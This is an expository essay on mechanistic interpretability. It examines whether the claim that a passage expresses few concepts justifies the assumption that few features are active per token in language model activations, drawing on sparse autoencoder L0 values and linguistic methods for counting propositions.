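# How many concepts a text expresses and how many features a language model has active while reading it

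## What are the two claims, and why are they confused?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the mechanisms inside neural networks and how they relate to what the networks do (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field). Much of the work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, assumes sparsity, meaning that at any moment a model represents only a few of the many properties it can represent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the key assumptions of sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that split a model's internal state into separate, nameable parts.

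People often defend the assumption by arguing that a sentence is about only a few things, so a model reading it should represent only a few things. The premise may well be true, but getting from a claim about meaning to a claim about a list of numbers inside a network takes a further step that authors seldom write down.

### Tokens, layers and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector for each token, which is an ordered list of numbers, often a few thousand long. This vector is the activation at that layer and token. Each layer computes a result from the vector at a token position and adds it to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Layers can also bring in information from earlier positions, so the vector at one word may hold a lot of information about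 the preceding text.

The individual numbers in such a vector rarely have a clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the usual starting point for this work, treats features as directions instead. The model represents a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation. If a feature for French text has the value 2 and a feature for music has the value 1, the activation contains twice the French direction plus the music direction. A feature is active when its value is above zero.

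The term "feature" is still loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively favour defining features as properties of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They hesitate to equate features with human concepts, because a model might discover useful properties that people do not yet understand. They also want the term to cover neurons that help to produce certain words, so from the start it included more than what a text says.

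A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more if the directions may overlap a little. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in the features whose directions overlap with it.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. Red, green and blue point towards the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that three features share the two dimensions of a plane, and colours mix by addition. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red lands on the same spot as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. Allowing at most two of the three at once removes the ambiguity but also excludes salmon and white. Sparsity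 is therefore very important to the approach, because when too many features are active together, the vector no longer determines which ones they are.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rebuild each of a model's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Some SAEs keep only the *K* largest values and set the rest to zero, while others are trained with a penalty on activity. L0 is the number of dictionary entries in use for one token. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reserve "feature" for what the model itself operates on and call the SAE's entries "latents". The distinction is useful because L0 counts latents rather than features. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the related worry that splitting up activations may reveal patterns in their statistics that the model's own computations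 never use.

### The text claim and the activation claim

The text claim is that a passage expresses only a few concepts, where a concept is a unit of meaning that a reader would say the text expresses. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The headline is about tennis, mentions Djokovic and Nadal, and reports a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. The list ends with "and so on", but it is still short compared with everything a text could be about.

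The activation claim concerns one layer *l* and one token *t*. Call the activation there *h*. The claim is that

*h* ≈ *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₖ*w*ₖ

where the *w*'s are *k* feature directions out of *n* in total, the *x*'s are positive amounts, and *k* is small.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, ask for *k*, the number of active features, to be far below *d*, the length of the vector. Ivanitskiy and colleagues work out when a simple readout (a matrix multiplication, a shift and a cut-off at zero) can tell exactly which features are active. They prove that it succeeds for almost all randomly chosen sets of features when *k* is well below *d*/log *n*, where *n* is the total number of features. A guarantee for every possible set holds only up to about √*d* at best. For a vector of 4,000 numbers and a million features, these limits are roughly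 290 and 63, and the constants in the proof reduce the first figure by a factor of more than eight. So "few" active features means something like tens. Other ways of reading the vector may tolerate more, but a thousand would be a lot.

The two claims differ in what they count, meanings or directions, and in the unit they count over. A sentence of 20 tokens produces 800 activations in a model with 40 layers, and the activation claim applies to each one separately. Even authors who mean the network's features use different units. Deng and colleagues refer to the features active in any input, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) refers to those active during any computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced a large set of free SAEs, refers to those active in a given activation. These counts could be very different, because a model might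 use thousands of features over a page of text but never more than twenty in one activation.

### Rarity

Arguments for sparsity often rest on a different claim, that features are rare, meaning that each is active on only a small share of all tokens. This does not imply the activation claim, which is that only a few features are active on each token. If there are enough features, many can be active on every token even though each one is rare.

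The expected number of active features at a token is the sum of their individual probabilities of being active, whether or not the features are independent of one another. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, write this sum as *E* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ. If a million features are each active on 1 token in 10,000, the expected number active at once is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000, or 100. If each is active on 1 token in 1,000, the expected number is 1,000. Each feature is still rare, but a vector of 4,000 numbers would have to represent a thousand of them at a time, on average.

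Assuming that each feature is even rarer does not settle how many are active at once, because the number of features that models actually use remains poorly understood, according to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models know of people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably make up far fewer than one in a million tokens. But Google DeepMind supposes that a model can detect millions or even billions of features. If a billion features were each active on one token in a million, an average of 1,000 would again be active on each token.

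Real frequencies are also uneven, and common features can account for most of the sum. Fifty features that are each active on half of all tokens add 25 to the average count. The average is also a poor guide to the count on any particular token. If the million features in the example were independent, nearly every token would have between 70 and 130 of them active. But features of real text surely occur in groups, since a word in a concert review is likely to involve many musical properties together. The same average of 100 could then come from many tokens with few active features and some tokens with very many.

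Having only a few features active on each token does imply that features are rare on average, though the converse is false. If every token has only *k* of *n* features active, the average feature is active on *k*/*n* of tokens, which is a tiny share when *n* is large.

### How the claims meet in the literature

Elhage and colleagues base their argument on how rarely each feature is active. They note that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and are not part of a clause describing music. They simulate this rarity with data in which each feature is zero with a fixed probability, then train small networks to store the features and recover them. When five features are always active, a network with two dimensions stores only the two most important. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged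 as a pentagon.

Rare features can share space because they are seldom active together. Two independent features that are each active on 1 token in 10,000 are both active on only 1 in 100 million, so they can overlap with almost no interference. The number of features active at once, *k*, is also small in the paper's toy networks, but only because those networks have so few features. One experiment uses 100 features and, at one setting, makes each active 1% of the time, so on average one is active. With a million features at the same frequency, the average would be 10,000.

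Elhage and colleagues point out that compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, defines sparsity by the number of non-zero entries, whereas they define it by the probability that an entry is zero. They connect the two by making *k* proportional to the number of features, *n*, times the probability that each is active. If that probability is fixed, *k* grows in proportion to *n*. Researchers can set the expected number of active features in a simulation, but not in a trained language model. Liu and colleagues, who use a similar toy model, set it to one by default.

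Other authors pass over the step quickly. Google DeepMind states the activation claim outright, that an activation mixes a small number of features, and supports it with the example that a model will consider relativity when asked about Einstein but probably not when writing about omelettes. This example shows only how often relativity comes up, and it would hold even if ten thousand other features were active while the model wrote about omelettes. Deng and colleagues likewise call sparsity a natural assumption, reasoning that most features should be active on relatively few inputs.

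Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from the text instead. Their main thesis is that SAEs are good at discovering concepts that researchers did not think to look for, even if simpler methods do better at detecting or steering known ones. When they introduce the method, they justify sparsity by writing that a whole dataset may span many concepts, while "a single datapoint (a sentence or image) often contains very few". This argument is sensible for some of the early SAEs they describe, which took the image itself as input, so that the datapoint and the vector were the same thing. But the same introduction explains that, for language models, researchers train SAEs on the representations of individual tokens. The argument supports a sparse description of the sentence, and would extend to the vector if the vector did nothing except describe the sentence.

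A text-embedding model turns a whole text into one vector meant to record its content, so concepts and features can both be counted per text. Peng and colleagues test their theory of atomic features on two such models. The theory assumes that every text needs at most *K* concepts out of a very large stock, and that the vector is a weighted sum of the matching directions. About 70% of the features in their SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in all the larger ones, up to 131,072 entries. This is decent support for a sparse account of embeddings. A language model instead uses its vector at each token to predict what comes next.

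### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument from text to activation runs as follows.

1. A passage expresses only a few concepts.
2. Each feature stands for a concept, and each concept takes up at most a few features.
3. While the model reads the passage, the features active at any layer and token stand only for concepts that the passage expresses.
4. Therefore only a few features are active at any layer and token.

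Premise 3 usually goes unstated. Deng and colleagues come closest to stating it when they equate the features in an activation with "the features present in the input". Without it, premises 1 and 2 don't limit what else the vector may hold.

Premise 2 is also open to doubt. A table in the position paper by Peng and colleagues includes an SAE feature for "something that ends in 'it'", a spelling pattern that no reader would list among the things a passage expresses. But premise 3 is the larger gap in the argument, and it is hard to see why training would make it true. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so anything that helps with prediction is worth representing, whether or not the text expresses it. Whether *k* stays small depends on whether this adds a handful of features or several hundred.

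Premise 3 could fail in three ways. Suppose a model has reached the words "Twelve eggs cost three euros, so one egg costs" in the middle of a long cookbook.

- **Intermediate results.** The model may work out something that neither the sentence nor its continuation states, such as that three euros are 300 cents.
- **Preparation for coming words.** At the word "costs" it may already represent the price, the word "cents" after it, and several rival continuations that will never appear on the page.
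- **Context carried forward.** It may still represent the recipe that the eggs are for, the country where the author lives and the chatty tone of the earlier chapters. One could reply that the passage is really the whole book, so that the text does express all of this. But then premise 1 is in trouble, because a book expresses a great many concepts.

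## How can the concepts in a passage be counted?

Checking whether a passage expresses only a few concepts requires first choosing a unit to count. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have each chosen one for their own purposes, such as predicting what readers remember or checking the facts in a chatbot's answer.

### Propositions

The oldest of these units comes from the psychology of reading. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) represents the meaning of a text as a list of propositions. A proposition has a predicate, usually a verb, adjective, adverb or connecting word, and one or more arguments, the things the predicate applies to. "The students complained" becomes (COMPLAIN, STUDENT). An analyst goes through the text in order and writes a proposition for each word that acts as a predicate.

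Kintsch and van Dijk use the opening paragraph of a psychology report about students who had Black Panther stickers on their cars and complained of police harassment. They divide its 5 sentences and 124 words into 46 propositions, between 7 and 12 per sentence. The first sentence describes clashes in the summer of 1969, and "violent", "bloody" and "early" each get a separate proposition. Kintsch and van Dijk use the word "concept" for the parts of a proposition, and the 7 propositions in this sentence are built from 11 different concepts, so their method gives a count of 7 or 11 depending on which unit is counted.

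Some evidence suggests that propositions affect how people read. Kintsch and van Dijk cite an earlier experiment in which the time people took to read a sentence depended on how many propositions it contained rather than how many words.

*Automatic measurement of propositional idea density from part-of-speech tagging* (Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2008) presents CPIDR, a program that counts the propositions in a text. It labels each word's part of speech and counts roughly one proposition for every verb, adjective, adverb, preposition and conjunction. Further rules adjust the total, so that "may have been singing" counts once, and "is" counts before a noun phrase but not before an adjective. Dividing the total by the number of words gives the propositional density, or idea density. "The old gray mare has a very large nose" has 5 propositions in 9 words: the mare has a nose, she is old,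 she is gray, the nose is large, and it is very large.

Ordinary language has about half a proposition per word. In 847 words of test text, CPIDR counted 436 propositions and a newer version counted 434, according to the newer version's page on PyPI, a repository of Python software. *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* gives averages of 0.56 and 0.57 per word for people who did and did not go on to develop psychosis. The paragraph about the students has a lower ratio, 0.37, partly because the handmade list leaves out some words that the program would count, such as the verb "punctuated".

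Brown and colleagues tested the program on 80 samples of speech. Its totals correlated at 0.97 with totals that two human raters had agreed on, and were about 5% higher. Totals from five raters working separately correlated with one another at only 0.82. These figures compare totals, so they don't show that any two raters picked out the same propositions.

### Meaning graphs

*Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013) introduced Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns each sentence into a graph. The nodes are concepts and the links are relations, of which there are about 100 kinds. "The boy wants to go" has three nodes, for *boy*, *want* and *go*, and *boy* is linked to both verbs because the boy does the wanting and the going.

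Annotators draw the graphs by hand, which takes 7 to 10 minutes per sentence. They try to give the same graph to sentences with the same basic meaning, such as "The girl adjusted the machine" and "The girl made adjustments to the machine". The graphs leave out articles, tense, the difference between singular and plural, and most prepositions.

The many short examples in the documentation mostly have between half a node and one node per word. Banarescu and colleagues draw five nodes for the 11-word sentence "The soldier hummed to the girl as she walked to town". The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) Annotation Release 3.0*, a collection of 59,255 sentences with their graphs, illustrates the format with an eight-node graph of the nine-word sentence "Pascale was charged with public intoxication and resisting arrest".

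Banarescu and colleagues measure agreement by scoring the overlap between two graphs of the same sentence from 0 to 1. Four experts' graphs averaged 0.83 on news and 0.79 on web text against a version the experts had agreed on together. Newly trained annotators' graphs scored 0.71 against each other. This test is stricter than the one for CPIDR because it compares the graphs' contents, not just their size.

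### Atomic facts

Researchers who check language models' output need units that can be true or false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps essentially the same definition. Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model first split each biography into facts, and human annotators then revised the results.

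The biographies averaged 111 to 155 words and 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system, and ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts each. The biographies therefore had roughly one fact for every four words, or half the usual density of propositions, although the texts are of different kinds. A lower density makes sense because a fact has to be a complete statement that a source such as Wikipedia could support.

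### Counting the Dallas sentence

Interpretability researchers have studied how a model completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The table shows the units counted in this sentence under the rules of CPIDR and the 2013 rules of AMR, with each unit assigned to the word that introduces it.

| Word | Propositions (CPIDR) | Concepts (AMR) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| capital | 0 | 1 |
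| of | 1 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| state | 0 | 1 |
| containing | 1 | 1 |
| Dallas | 0 | 2 |
| is | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2 or 3** | **5** |

"Containing" is the only word that both CPIDR and AMR count. CPIDR does not count nouns, because they are what propositions are about. It counts "is" if a noun phrase follows, such as a city's name. AMR turns the nouns into nodes and turns "of" and "is" into links. "Dallas" gets two nodes because *Named Entities (AMR annotation guidance)* requires one for the name and one for the type of thing named, so the graph includes *city* even though that word is not in the sentence.

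The unfinished sentence contains no atomic facts because it does not state anything. Adding "Austin" produces one fact, or three if the annotator also lists that Dallas is in a state and that this state has a capital.

The AMR count also depends on the edition of the rules. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium, annotators now use an extra node for the relation in nouns like "brother" and "capital", which raised "my brother" from two nodes to four. If "capital" follows the same pattern, the Dallas sentence has seven concepts instead of five, though its meaning is the same.

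### What moves the count

The number of concepts counted in a passage depends on how finely it is divided. Covington (2012), in *CPIDR 5.1 User Manual*, discusses the sentence "The fine-quality wool of the Merino sheep causes their popularity". One version of CPIDR counts three propositions in it, a later version counts four, and the manual on which the program is based gives five, because it treats "Merino" like an adjective. Covington thinks "Merino sheep" is probably a single compound word for most people who know the term. By that reasoning, "capital city" is one concept for anyone who knows the phrase, but could be two for someone still learning English.

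AMR has similar oddities. It represents "history teacher" as a person who teaches history, which takes three nodes, but "history professor" takes only two, because English has no suitable verb for what professors do. One could also split "capital" into a city, a government and the relation between them. Kintsch and van Dijk write that nobody has devised an adequate way to build meanings out of elementary parts, so there is no agreed point at which to stop splitting.

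Dividing a text more coarsely gives a much smaller count. Kintsch and van Dijk describe how readers reduce a text to its gist by dropping details and merging propositions. Repeating this eventually leaves a single proposition that is more or less a title. People who summarised the whole report about the students straight after reading it used an average of 8.4 propositions for the opening paragraph, and people who summarised it three months later used 6.2, compared with 46 in the full list. The claim that a text expresses only a few concepts probably sounds right because people think of the gist, as with the tennis headline in the previous section.

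**Implications and presuppositions.** "The capital of the state containing Dallas" presupposes that Dallas is in a state and that the state has a capital. It also refers to Texas, which none of the counts includes. Leaving out everything unstated would be too strict, because much of what a text conveys is implicit. AURA Lab's *model of text comprehension* gives the example "The thief fled. The police gave chase". Any reader gathers that the police were chasing the thief because of the theft.

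A list of everything a passage implies would be endless. Kintsch and van Dijk observe that if Peter went to Paris by train, he presumably went into the station to buy a ticket, and his leg muscles contracted. They add only the unstated propositions that a reader needs to connect the stated ones. This rule is sensible for studying comprehension, but a different purpose could justify a much longer list.

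These methods mostly leave out grammar, tone, language and genre. Brown and colleagues note that "Steve eats chocolate cake" and "Steve was to have eaten chocolate cake" have the same propositions, even though the second suggests that he didn't eat any. AMR likewise doesn't distinguish real events from imagined ones. The Dallas sentence is in English, in the present tense, about a single capital, neutral in tone, unfinished, and similar to a quiz question. Counting these six properties would raise the AMR total from 5 to 11. Few readers would mention them if asked what the sentence expresses, but each affects which word is likely to come next.

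### From passages to tokens

The count for a passage grows with its length. At an average of half a proposition per word, a 20-word sentence has about 10 propositions and a 500-word page has about 250, though some of them will repeat each other. A token adds less than half a proposition on average. In the Dallas sentence, no word adds more than two units under either method.

Only the count of what each token adds has the same unit as an activation, but assigning meanings to single tokens is partly a convention. The table assigns "of" the proposition linking the capital to the state, though the reader does not learn what the capital belongs to until two words later.

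This count also leaves out what the reader remembers. The word "is" adds one proposition at most, but a reader who reaches it must still remember the capital, the state and Dallas to know what should follow. Kintsch and van Dijk include memory in their model of reading. In their example, the reader takes in one sentence at a time and keeps four propositions from the text so far. At the second sentence about the students, the reader has 12 new propositions and 4 old ones, which together contain 23 different concepts.

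They chose the number four arbitrarily. Their model fitted what people remembered of the paragraph almost as well when it kept one, two or three propositions, but it did not fit when it kept ten. This evidence comes from a single paragraph and from human readers, who can also search their long-term memory or look back at the page. It doesn't set a limit for a language model.

Once the method is fixed, the claim that a text expresses few concepts holds up well for a single sentence. The three methods give between 3 and 12 units for ordinary sentences. Dividing each sentence into twice as many units and adding ten properties of grammar and style would still leave the total in the tens, which is about what "few" can mean for an activation. By the same methods, the claim is false for a page unless one counts only the gist. Even for a sentence, it holds only because the person counting leaves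 out most of what a reader could infer.

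## How many features are active at one token?

Researchers usually estimate the number of active features by training an SAE and reporting its L0, the number of dictionary entries it uses per token. Published values range from about 10 to about 300. Researchers largely choose these values themselves, more directly with some types of SAE than with others, so the values are weaker evidence than they seem that only a few features are active at once.

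### How each type of SAE gets its L0

An SAE's encoder gives every dictionary entry a value, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions in those amounts. The main types of SAE differ in how they set most of the values to zero. For example, suppose the activation at one token contains four perpendicular directions in the amounts 9, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the activation at the next token contains them in the amounts 5, 4, 3 and 2.

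Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a penalty on the size of the values, known as an L1 penalty. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the rebuilt version, the *z*'s are the values of the entries (never negative), and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the best value for a direction present in the amount *a* is *a* − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 3, every amount shrinks by 1.5, which leaves one active entry at the first token and four at the second. With λ = 6, the counts are one and two.

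The count therefore depends on both the activations and the researcher's choice of λ. Researchers often try several values of λ and compare the results. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) automates this search by adjusting λ during training until L0 reaches a chosen target. But the penalty doesn't give complete control over L0. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), every SAE of one type had an L0 below 25, even with a small λ.

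A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values and discards the rest. With *k* = 2, it keeps 9 and 1 at the first token and 5 and 4 at the second. The researcher sets the count, and it is the same for a full stop as for a technical term. The count falls below *k* only if fewer than *k* values are positive.

BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of tokens instead. For a batch of *B* tokens, it keeps the *B* × *k* largest values. In the example, an average of two per token means keeping the four largest values, 9, 5, 4 and 3, so the first token gets one entry and the second gets three. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that this reconstructs activations better than TopK at the same average. This is decent evidence that some tokens need more entries than others, but the researcher still sets the average. Barez and colleagues explain that a fixed cut-off replaces the ranking after training,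 so that the result for one text does not depend on the other texts in the batch.

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each entry. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. If all four thresholds in the example were 1.5, the counts would be one and four, as with the weaker L1 penalty, but without shrinking. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced this type, trains the thresholds with a penalty on the number of active entries, so the researcher again chooses the penalty's strength rather than the count.

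Google DeepMind's newer suite of SAEs goes further. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, choose a target *L*\* and use the penalty

λ(2/*L*\*)(L0 − *L*\*)²

which is zero when L0 equals the target and grows in both directions. An SAE that could manage with fewer entries therefore has a reason to use more. Training can still miss a target of this kind. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which used a similar penalty with a target of 256, adding random noise brought L0 down to 122 in one case and pushed it 30% above the target in another.

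### Reported values

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using an L1 penalty, and each SAE used fewer than 300 entries per token on average. They set the penalty's weight, λ, to 5 for all three and acknowledged that other values might have worked better.

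More recent releases cover many models and layers. *Gemma Scope 2* has SAEs for all five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen developers, has TopK SAEs for seven Qwen models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on ten models to examine the usual measures of SAE quality.

The main such measure is variance explained, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. A perfect copy scores 100%, and always guessing the average activation scores 0%.

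| Source | Model | Layers | Dictionary size | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Under 300 on average | At least 65% |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | About 16,000 and 256,000 | Targets of 10 and 100 | Plotted as curves |
| McDougall and colleagues | Same models | Four per model | About 16,000 to 1 million | Targets of 10, 50 and 150 | Plotted as curves |
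| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | About 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 and 100 | Not in the release's overview |
| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2 | Middle | 3,072 | 64 | 99.6% |
| Delisle and Tan | Qwen-2.5-7B | Middle | 14,336 | 64 | 99.96% |

The round numbers in the L0 column suggest that researchers picked them. For five of its seven models, *Qwen-Scope* offers SAEs of the same size for the same layer with L0 at both 50 and 100, but the model itself doesn't have two different numbers of active features. On two other Qwen3 models, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an L0 of 192.

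People who download SAEs also choose an L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) studies Gemma 3 with SAEs whose L0 is between 10 and 20. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies the older Gemma 2 with the "canonical" SAEs from Google DeepMind's first suite, which have an average L0 close to 100.

In McDougall and colleagues' tests on the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, SAEs with a higher L0 rebuilt activations better, and their entries were about as easy to interpret. Neither measure peaked at a particular L0 over the range they tested, so these results don't show which L0 is right.

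### Why the numbers are not comparable

According to the table, 64 entries are enough to describe an activation in Qwen-2.5-7B almost perfectly, while nearly 300 leave up to a third of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet unexplained. These figures don't show that Claude has more active features, or even that its SAEs are worse.

One problem is that dictionaries divide things up differently. In feature splitting, a broad entry in a small SAE splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE has an entry for popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, while their largest has an entry for the bridge itself. L0 need not change if narrow entries replace a broad one, but it rises if they are active alongside it.

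Even a small dictionary can spread one property over several entries. In a one-layer model with a dictionary of 4,096 entries, Bricken and colleagues found an entry that is active on Arabic script except for the prefix meaning "the", where a second entry is active instead. A third is active on the first token of characters that take two tokens.

L0 can also undercount the properties present. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) describes feature absorption, in which the entry for a specific property also represents a more general one, whose own entry stays inactive. An SAE might have one entry for "red" and another for "any colour except red", so a red object activates one entry instead of two. Training favours this arrangement because it reconstructs the same activation with fewer active entries.

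An SAE's dictionary can have many more entries than are in use. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, about 65% of the 34 million entries were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were active at least once. In their smallest SAE, only about 2% were inactive.

#### Weak activations

L0 counts an entry that is barely active the same as one that dominates the activation. Bricken and colleagues checked what their main Arabic entry responds to. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. That share was 98% when the entry was strongly active and only 25% when it was barely active.

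The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds most strongly to mentions of the bridge and more weakly to other bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

Weak activations could be noise, interference from overlapping directions, or signs of something the model does represent. L0 is too high if it counts noise and too low if it leaves out real features. A JumpReLU SAE removes values below its thresholds, whereas an SAE with an L1 penalty can keep very small ones, so the two types differ in what counts as "active".

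#### The part left out

An SAE's L0 covers only the part of the model's activations that the SAE reconstructs. The unexplained third of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet could contain many more features, a few large ones, or structure that can't be described as feature directions. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs find, and they list measuring how much SAEs miss as an open problem.

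A high score for variance explained doesn't rule this out either. Delisle and Tan show that some models have a few extremely large activation values, which put nearly all of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can get a very high score by reconstructing that direction well. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. The SAE leaves only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but this equals a third of the roughly 0.1% in all the other directions.

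In Delisle and Tan's tests, SAEs with 64 active entries left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Excluding the main direction has less effect on *Gemma Scope 2*, where it roughly doubles the unexplained share.

The large direction also affects what L0 counts. Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs often rebuild it from several entries whose other effects cancel out, and that each training run finds a different set. Each of these entries counts toward L0, although together they represent one direction.

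Finally, SAEs differ in what they are trained on. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five suites and finds that they differ in the type of model, the training text and the part of the layer. *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream, while *Gemma Scope 2* also covers the separate outputs that each layer adds to it. Because the residual stream accumulates these outputs, there is no reason to expect an SAE trained on it to have the same L0 as one trained on a single output.

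### Attempts to measure the count

Deng and colleagues tried in 2023 to estimate the number of active features rather than set it. They used sparse coding, which searches directly for a dictionary and for the values that best rebuild each activation, instead of training an encoder to produce those values. The search still uses an L1 penalty, so simply counting the non-zero values would have the same problems as L0. Deng and colleagues therefore compared four measures:

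- the average number of non-zero values;
- the final value of the training objective, meaning the squared error plus the penalty;
- the sum of the values divided by the largest value;
- the "normalised loss", which is the training objective divided by λ times the largest value.

The third measure equals the number of active features if they all have the same value. With values of 4, 4 and 4, it is 3. Adding a stray value of 0.04 raises it only to 3.01, but raises the simple count to 4. The normalised loss gives the same answer as the third measure when the reconstruction is perfect, and a higher one when the reconstruction misses some of the activation. Both measures can undercount when real features differ in strength. For example, one feature at 10 and ten features at 1 give 2, though 11 features are active.

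The measures were tested on artificial data made by adding up known numbers of features. The third and fourth measures were close to the true number when they gave results below about 20. Above that they levelled off, so moderately large and very large numbers of features gave similar results. The count of non-zero values was too high. The third and fourth measures also distinguished three datasets built from sparse features from three that were not.

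The measures may become less accurate when there are far more features in total than dimensions. In that case, even data built from sparse features starts to look like random vectors drawn from a bell curve. Superposition is supposed to produce this situation in real models.

The first tests on language models used token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Deng and colleagues examined small BERT models, models trained on simple children's stories, GPT-2, and GPT-Neo. The normalised loss was far lower than for random vectors and within the range where it had worked on artificial data. The number of active features grew more slowly than the length of the vector. This is good evidence that embeddings are sparse, but an embedding represents a single token without context, so it has much less to represent than a later activation.

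Deng and colleagues then compared all the layers of four BERT models reading the abstracts of Wikipedia articles. Every layer was sparse by their measure. The embeddings had the fewest active features, and the number rose in the middle layers and fell again near the end. They suggest that a model first detects more high-level features and then keeps only those it needs to predict the next token. The first half of this explanation is plausible, but the second would need some adjustment because BERT fills in missing words rather than predicting the next one.

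McDougall and colleagues found the same shape in much newer models. They trained SAE-like networks that cover several layers at once and can divide a fixed number of active entries among those layers. The share per layer rose through the model and dropped near the end. They chose the total, but training determined how it was divided, so the division is more informative than a separate L0 for each layer. If this pattern holds generally, a small count at the embeddings or the final layer is a poor guide to the middle layers, which interpretability researchers often study.

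Bricken and colleagues had also tried to determine the count from the data. They considered choosing the SAE that gave the shortest total description of the activations, counting the information in both the active entries and the leftover error. Some SAEs with an L0 in the hundreds did better on this measure than sparser ones because they left less error. However, the measure generally did not match how interpretable the entries seemed, so the researchers relied on a mixture of other signs, including reading through the entries by hand. They therefore preferred a lower count partly because they wanted entries that people could understand.

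*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) also suggests that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. It argues that there is a correct L0, and that an SAE mixes features together if its L0 is too low or too high. The paper bases its estimate on an indirect measure that finds the correct L0 in toy models. In real language models, the measure picks out roughly the L0 at which a few SAE entries best detect known properties of a text. However, the correct L0 depends on the text used for training, and an SAE that best detects known properties may still leave out other parts of the activation.

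### Does complex text activate more features?

If the features active at a token mainly stood for what the text expresses, we would expect denser text to have more of them. The AdaptiveK study reports 103 features for a simple text and 394 for a complex one in Pythia-160M, a small language model, but these numbers mostly come from the study's design.

Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the complexity of 1,024-token texts from 0 to 10. A quarter of the score was for conceptual density, including the number of distinct concepts. The rest was for vocabulary, sentence structure, specialist knowledge, reasoning and reliance on outside context.

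They then trained a linear probe, which estimates the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The probe used only the activation at the last token of each text. Its estimates correlated with GPT-4.1-mini's scores at 0.72 in the smallest model they tested and at up to 0.81 in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. So the activation at one token contains a fair amount of information about how complex the preceding text was. This result doesn't depend on an SAE, but it doesn't measure how many features are active, since a single feature for difficulty could be enough for the probe.

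The probe's estimate, *c*, then determines how many entries a TopK SAE may use:

*k* = *k*ₘᵢₙ + (*k*ₘₐₓ − *k*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c*/10 − 0.5)))

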